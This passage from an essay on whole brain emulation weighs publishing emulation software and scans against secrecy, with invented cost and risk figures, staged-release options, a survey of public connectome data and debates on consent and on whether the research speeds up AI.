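| Running software | Start and copy a finished model | A model of someone, and hardware |
| A complete scan of a person | Make emulations of that person | Both kinds of software, and hardware |

A stranger who had the software and a scan would need only hardware to run the emulation. In the invented example, that means 20,000 linked processors at about $40,000 an hour in the early case, and 20 processors at $40 an hour in the late case. A saved state is even more useful to a stranger than a scan, because it needs no conversion.

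A project could not realistically publish the raw images of a brain, because sending two zettabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 50,000 years. A published scan would therefore be a processed map of a few petabytes, which would fit on 100 or so large hard drives. Outsiders could not check the map against the images, so they would have to trust whoever made it.

Nobody can undo a release once other people have downloaded the files. If the project stopped publishing updates, the released code would gradually become outdated. But a scan doesn't go out of date in the same way, because better chips and software let its holders run more copies of the same person at lower cost.

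### Why the advice depends on security

Eckersley and Sandberg think that publishing emulation technology makes it safer if owners can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but that openness may be more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They lean towards thinking that computers can be secured, so they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free software.

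When computers are secure, openness helps mainly by reducing the leader's share of emulated work. While the example programme keeps its methods secret, it runs every emulation in the world. If it publishes its software and others have scans to run, they can run as many emulations as their processors will hold. The programme owns about 0.5% of the world's processors. If the other owners used one processor in twenty for emulations, the programme's share of emulated work would fall from 100% to about 10%.

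Outsiders could also inspect the software and might find a hidden command that makes every emulation obey one person, or a mistake that slowly changes emulations' personalities. Rivals who know how many emulations a given number of processors can run are also less likely to misjudge one another's strength, and such misjudgments can start wars.

If computers are insecure, a gang that owns few processors could download published emulation software and run it on machines it had hijacked. If most owners used the same published program, one flaw could let an attacker into all of their clusters. Publication would help both attackers and defenders find such a flaw, and the attackers might find it first.

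A good objection to secrecy in an insecure world is that it probably wouldn't work. If thieves can get into any computer, they can steal the code too. The best thieves, probably foreign intelligence services, would then have the programme's secrets, while honest companies and universities would not. Secrecy would still keep the code from less capable criminals for a while. That would help little in the early case, when they have no cluster to run it on, and much more in the late case.

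### Three holders or 500

The usual argument for secrecy is that the more people have a dangerous technology, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse it. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the rest. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one misuses it is

1 − 0.99*ⁿ*

That gives 3% for three holders, 50% for 69 and more than 99% for 500.

These numbers look decisive, but they count a failed theft and the conquest of the world as the same event. What matters is whether one misuser can do lasting harm before the others respond. If *s* is the chance that a misuser manages this, the risk is

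1 − (1 − 0.01*s*)*ⁿ*

If the number of holders rises from three to 500, *s* has to fall by a factor of about 167 for the risk to stay the same.

A fall that large is plausible for takeover. With three equal holders, one has to double its capacity once to match the other two combined, while with 500 it has to grow 499-fold, which takes about nine doublings. At one doubling a month, the others would have nine months to notice and react instead of one, even if they did not grow. They would also have their own emulations to help.

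But some lasting harm doesn't require anyone to outgrow the others. A holder might use emulated biologists to develop a disease, or erase a rival's data centres and all their backups. Having more holders does little to prevent this. To illustrate with invented probabilities, going from three holders to 500 might cut a misuser's chance of taking over from 50% to 0.01%, but leave the chance of lasting damage without a takeover at 2%.

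| Outcome | Three holders | 500 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody misuses the technology | 3% | Over 99% |
| Somebody takes over | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| Somebody does other lasting damage | 0.06% | 9.5% |

On these figures, releasing the technology to 500 holders nearly eliminates the risk of takeover but makes the world more dangerous overall. If takeover and other lasting damage are equally bad, three holders and 500 are equally risky when a misuser has about a 0.3% chance of doing such damage, and 500 are safer when the chance is lower. The disagreement about openness is therefore largely about how much harm a single misuser could do, and much less about how many there would be.

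The 1% chance probably also changes with the number of holders. An owner with only two rivals has more to gain from seizing power than one with 499, so the chance might be higher in a small group. If it were 10% for each of three holders, the chance that at least one would misuse the technology would be 27%. But a project that gives its technology to three partners can choose them, while a public release also reaches people the project would have turned down. Holders also may not act independently. In a war, many might misuse their emulations in the same week, when nobody would be free to stop them.

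### Four policies compared

A project does not have to choose between total secrecy and releasing everything. It could publish its software and keep the scans private. It could also release material in stages:

1. Publish animal data and wiring maps straight away.
2. Publish the conversion software once independent laboratories have tested an emulated mouse.
3. Publish the software for running human emulations once hired attackers have spent a year failing to steal a decoy file from a working cluster.
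4. Share scans of people only with named recipients, on terms those people accepted.

The table gives the likely effects of each policy.

| Policy | Computers | Takeover | Conflict | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything closed | Secure | Highest risk, because the leader keeps its monopoly | Low at first, but rivals may attack before they fall too far behind | Weak, because one owner decides whom to copy |
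| Everything closed | Insecure | Lower, because able thieves catch up | High, because secret thefts shift power suddenly | Grows as stolen copies spread |
| Code open, scans closed | Secure | Lower, once other projects have scans | Moderate, among a few owners who can estimate one another's strength | Moderate, because few people have been scanned |
| Code open, scans closed | Insecure | Low at first, but one gang could come out on top | High, because one stolen scan is enough to start a population | Strong, and it favours theft |
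| Staged release | Secure | Falls at each stage, if the stages come soon enough | Lowest, because power shifts in small steps | Moderate, and there is time to agree on rules |
| Staged release | Insecure | Much as with everything closed, because the later stages never come | High, for the same reason | Grows as stolen copies spread |
| Everything open | Secure | Lowest | Moderate to high, with many owners, each limited to its own hardware | Strongest, because profit margins nearly vanish |
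| Everything open | Insecure | Hard to predict, since one gang could win most stolen processors | Highest | Strongest, and it favours theft |

No policy is best in every column. Under secure computing, the policies that best prevent takeover also bring in more competitors, which strengthens selection. A reader who fears a dictator more than a slow loss of human values through competition should therefore want more openness than a reader with the opposite priority.

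In the early case, publishing the software is fairly safe even if computers are insecure, because only governments and large companies have enough chips in one place to run an emulation. But the rival could use the programme's software as soon as it had a scan, which would end the six-month lead. A project that hadn't begun scanning would still be about a year behind.

But software published in the early case will still be available in the late one. If engineers take 20 years to cut an emulation's needs from 20,000 processors to 20, anyone who can spend $40 an hour will eventually be able to use a file that only a few dozen organisations could use at first. Publishing the software would probably shorten those 20 years, because thousands of outside programmers would look for biological detail to remove. However, secrecy is unlikely to last 20 years. Other projects would have worked out the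 same methods by then, so keeping the software closed delays its spread by a few years at most.

In the late case, the number of people who can run emulations is limited mainly because scans are private. Publishing a single scan would let anyone with 20 processors start copies of that person. Publishing the software alone would help only projects that had paid for a scan or stolen one. If computers are secure, this should end the programme's monopoly without creating thousands of new owners. It would be risky if computers are insecure, because one stolen scan would be enough to run copies.

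A staged release seems the best choice for an owner who does not yet know how secure computers will be, because it postpones the irreversible steps. But a leader can always find a reason to postpone the next stage. If the example programme waits three months to publish and doubles its capacity every month, it grows eightfold before anyone else can start. After six months the rival has caught up on its own, and publishing does nothing to prevent a takeover by the programme. The programme could make its promise to publish more credible by giving the software to outside trustees at the start, with instructions to publish it on a fixed date unless most of them vote not to.

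### What is already public

Scientists already publish most of the general data. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the newsletter of a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, lists public data on fly and zebrafish connectomes and on large pieces of mouse and human brain tissue. One of these datasets, from the MICrONS Consortium, covers a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. The researchers recorded neurons while the mouse watched images and films, then mapped the wiring of the same tissue, so others can compare each cell's activity with its connections. In 1979 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, said such a map was impossible to produce.

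The 2025 survey of the field is also unusually open. *Data Repository* (Zanichelli and Schons, 2025) offers 24 datasets covering 1957 to 2025, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with attribution. Readers can copy the scripts and the code behind the figures, report mistakes and submit new data. Zanichelli and colleagues also provide a calculator that estimates the cost of an emulation project.

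Software for running brain models is also public. NEST, an open-source simulator, already includes a synapse type very close to the one in the richer reference model used earlier to estimate hardware needs. According to Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains*, OpenWorm's founders put together a team in early 2011 to make a complete open-source model of *C. elegans*. After more than a decade of open work, nobody has a validated emulation of the worm.

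Researchers lack the software to convert brain data into working emulations. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Research* describes this conversion as "almost non-existent". Researchers also can't easily tell whether a conversion has worked, because nobody knows what the correct result would be for a real brain. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025) is optimistic about the data, which it considers nearly sufficient to emulate animals with fewer than a million neurons.

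The foundation's Brain Emulation Challenge is an attempt to get around this. Its organisers generate an artificial brain whose circuits they know completely, then produce the images and recordings a laboratory would obtain from it. Contestants try to rebuild the working network from these data alone. The organisers score each result and show the contestants where they went wrong, then move on to more realistic brains. BrainGenix, the foundation's software platform, generates the artificial brains and simulates the scanning.

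The challenge is modelled on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures that helped computer vision advance quickly. The challenge's organisers hope that complete examples of emulation will cause "explosive growth in the field". The challenge is more relevant to both dangers than any public wiring map, because the winning methods would be early versions of the conversion software. Those methods could do little harm today, when nobody has scanned a person. But if the challenge succeeds, the most sensitive part of the software may become public long before anyone has decided whether it should.

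### Whether emulation research speeds up AI

Some critics think people shouldn't do this research at all, whether openly or in secret. They argue that researchers will learn to emulate parts of a brain long before they can emulate a whole one. These researchers might discover how neurons change during learning, or how a small piece of cortex processes information. AI developers would use such findings first, because they have more money and experience in turning them into products. On this view, emulation research does harm until it fully succeeds, and most projects will stop short of that.

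The critics doubt that the obvious ways around this would work. Findings would be hard to keep secret because the work would take many people many years, and some of them would leave for AI companies. A project couldn't copy brains without trying to understand them, because every practical plan relies on partial models to test its methods. If the project left out learning, the emulation might behave like its original for only a minute or so. If it used machine learning to fill the gaps in its knowledge, the result might become more capable without becoming more human. The critics worry less about mapping wiring than about discovering the brain's learning rules, so a project that accepts their argument would have the most reason to withhold those rules.

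People who hoped that emulation would make AI safer have worried about this for a long time. In an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to human-level AI (Salamon 2011, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*). But participants at a 2011 workshop organised by the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, opposed accelerating emulation technology. The online discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?* quotes their reasoning. They thought that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, which would probably lower the chance of a good outcome. They put that chance at only about 14% if AI designed from scratch came first.

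The workshop also judged that AI inspired by the brain would probably arrive before emulation. One commenter doubted this, because understanding neurons may bring us no closer to building a mind than understanding transistors does. Another replied that neurons, unlike transistors, are already suited to producing intelligence, and that the brain provides a working example of how to connect them. Engineers could also copy some of the brain's simpler subsystems before they understood the rest. The reply makes it plausible that brain-inspired AI would come before emulation, but doesn't show how much sooner.

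According to a rough calculation from 2026, investing $100 million in emulation research would bring advanced AI about one day closer. The calculation assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2%, or less than a day for every year until advanced AI arrives. More generous assumptions give about four days. The 3% is based partly on a list of important advances in AI. Neuroscience clearly inspired the original idea of a neural network and the image-recognition networks of 1989, but had no meaningful influence on transformers, the design behind today's language models.

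*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) also describes modern AI systems as fundamentally different from brains. That could mean neuroscience has little to offer AI developers, or that they have yet to use most of what it offers.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The calculation is a good guide to what a modest grant would do now. The critics are worried about a project that comes close to success, and they say neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far because it has not advanced very far. An average over past decades can't settle whether they are right. The calculation does include a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years. That raises the contribution of neuroscience from 3% to 10%, but the effect of $100 million would still be under three days a year.

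If AI keeps improving quickly, partial emulations will probably arrive too late to affect it. They would matter more if AI progress had stalled or governments had halted it, because a project that discovered the brain's learning rules might accidentally restart it. A government that halted AI would therefore have to decide whether to ban emulation research too.

Salamon was undecided about funding for a similar reason. She suggested paying for more computational neuroscience, which she expected to be the slowest part of the work, but said it would also speed up brain-like AI and she did not know whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger for people who doubt that humans can learn to control AI unaided and who worry less about brain-inspired AI. He also expected emulation to lengthen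 the leading project's head start, which might give it time to develop AI carefully, but publishing the software would take that time away.

### Consent to being copied

For the person who was scanned, a single misuser is enough to do harm, even if the rest of the world never notices. If 500 strangers hold her file and each has a 1% chance of mistreating her copies, at least one of them almost certainly will. The others may eventually stop the abuse, but they can't undo what the copies have been through.

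Scanning kills the original, so she has to give her consent before any emulation of her exists, and she can't later withdraw it herself. "I agree to be emulated" leaves nearly everything open. A usable agreement would have to settle at least these points:

- who may run her, and for what work
- how many copies may exist at once, and how long each may run
- whether anyone may delete or alter them
- whether the owner may sell, lend or publish the scan
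- who can enforce the terms after her death, and whether her copies can change them.

The 8,000 copies of the engineer all remember signing the agreement, but after a few months some may regret it. If a majority could vote to publish her saved state, the minority would be exposed too, because strangers could practice deceptions on a fresh copy and then use them on any of the others. If every copy had a veto, one unhappy copy could block a transfer that the other 7,999 wanted. It seems reasonable to require unanimity for publication, which is permanent, and a majority for decisions that the copies can later reverse.

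An emulation might also be unable to object. Sandberg, quoted in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a*, warned that emulations might have rights but be unable to express their wishes, or might have lives not worth living. The first human emulations are the most likely to have these problems, because their makers will still be correcting mistakes. Sandberg also asked when to switch such an emulation off and whether to store it indefinitely instead. The person scanned could answer both questions in advance, much as patients leave instructions about life support. The Carboncopies Foundation is working on an ethics framework that covers informed consent for patients.

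Someone might also be able to read a published scan's contents without running it. Carboncopies Foundation and a partner organisation offer $100,000 for the first demonstration of reading a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. If that becomes routine, a published scan would expose the original's passwords and medical history, along with whatever her friends and patients had told her in confidence. Those people never agreed to the release, and she can't consent on their behalf.

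None of these objections applies to software. An emulation might well want the programs it runs on to be open, so that it or someone it trusts can check them for hidden controls, while keeping its own file private. Enforcing the terms of consent would still depend on security. On a well-protected computer, an owner could encrypt the scan and divide the key among several guardians, so that no one could start a copy without their approval. But thieves who break into the machine while an emulation is running can copy it despite any agreement.

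Publishing a person's scan could endanger everyone else even if she freely consented. In the late case, a new scan might cost billions of dollars, so a volunteer who gave hers away would be by far the cheapest worker available. If she was reasonably capable, owners everywhere would run her, and her copies might fill half the world's two million places for emulations. Someone who wanted that much influence would have a strong reason to volunteer, and a regulator who checked only for consent would allow it.
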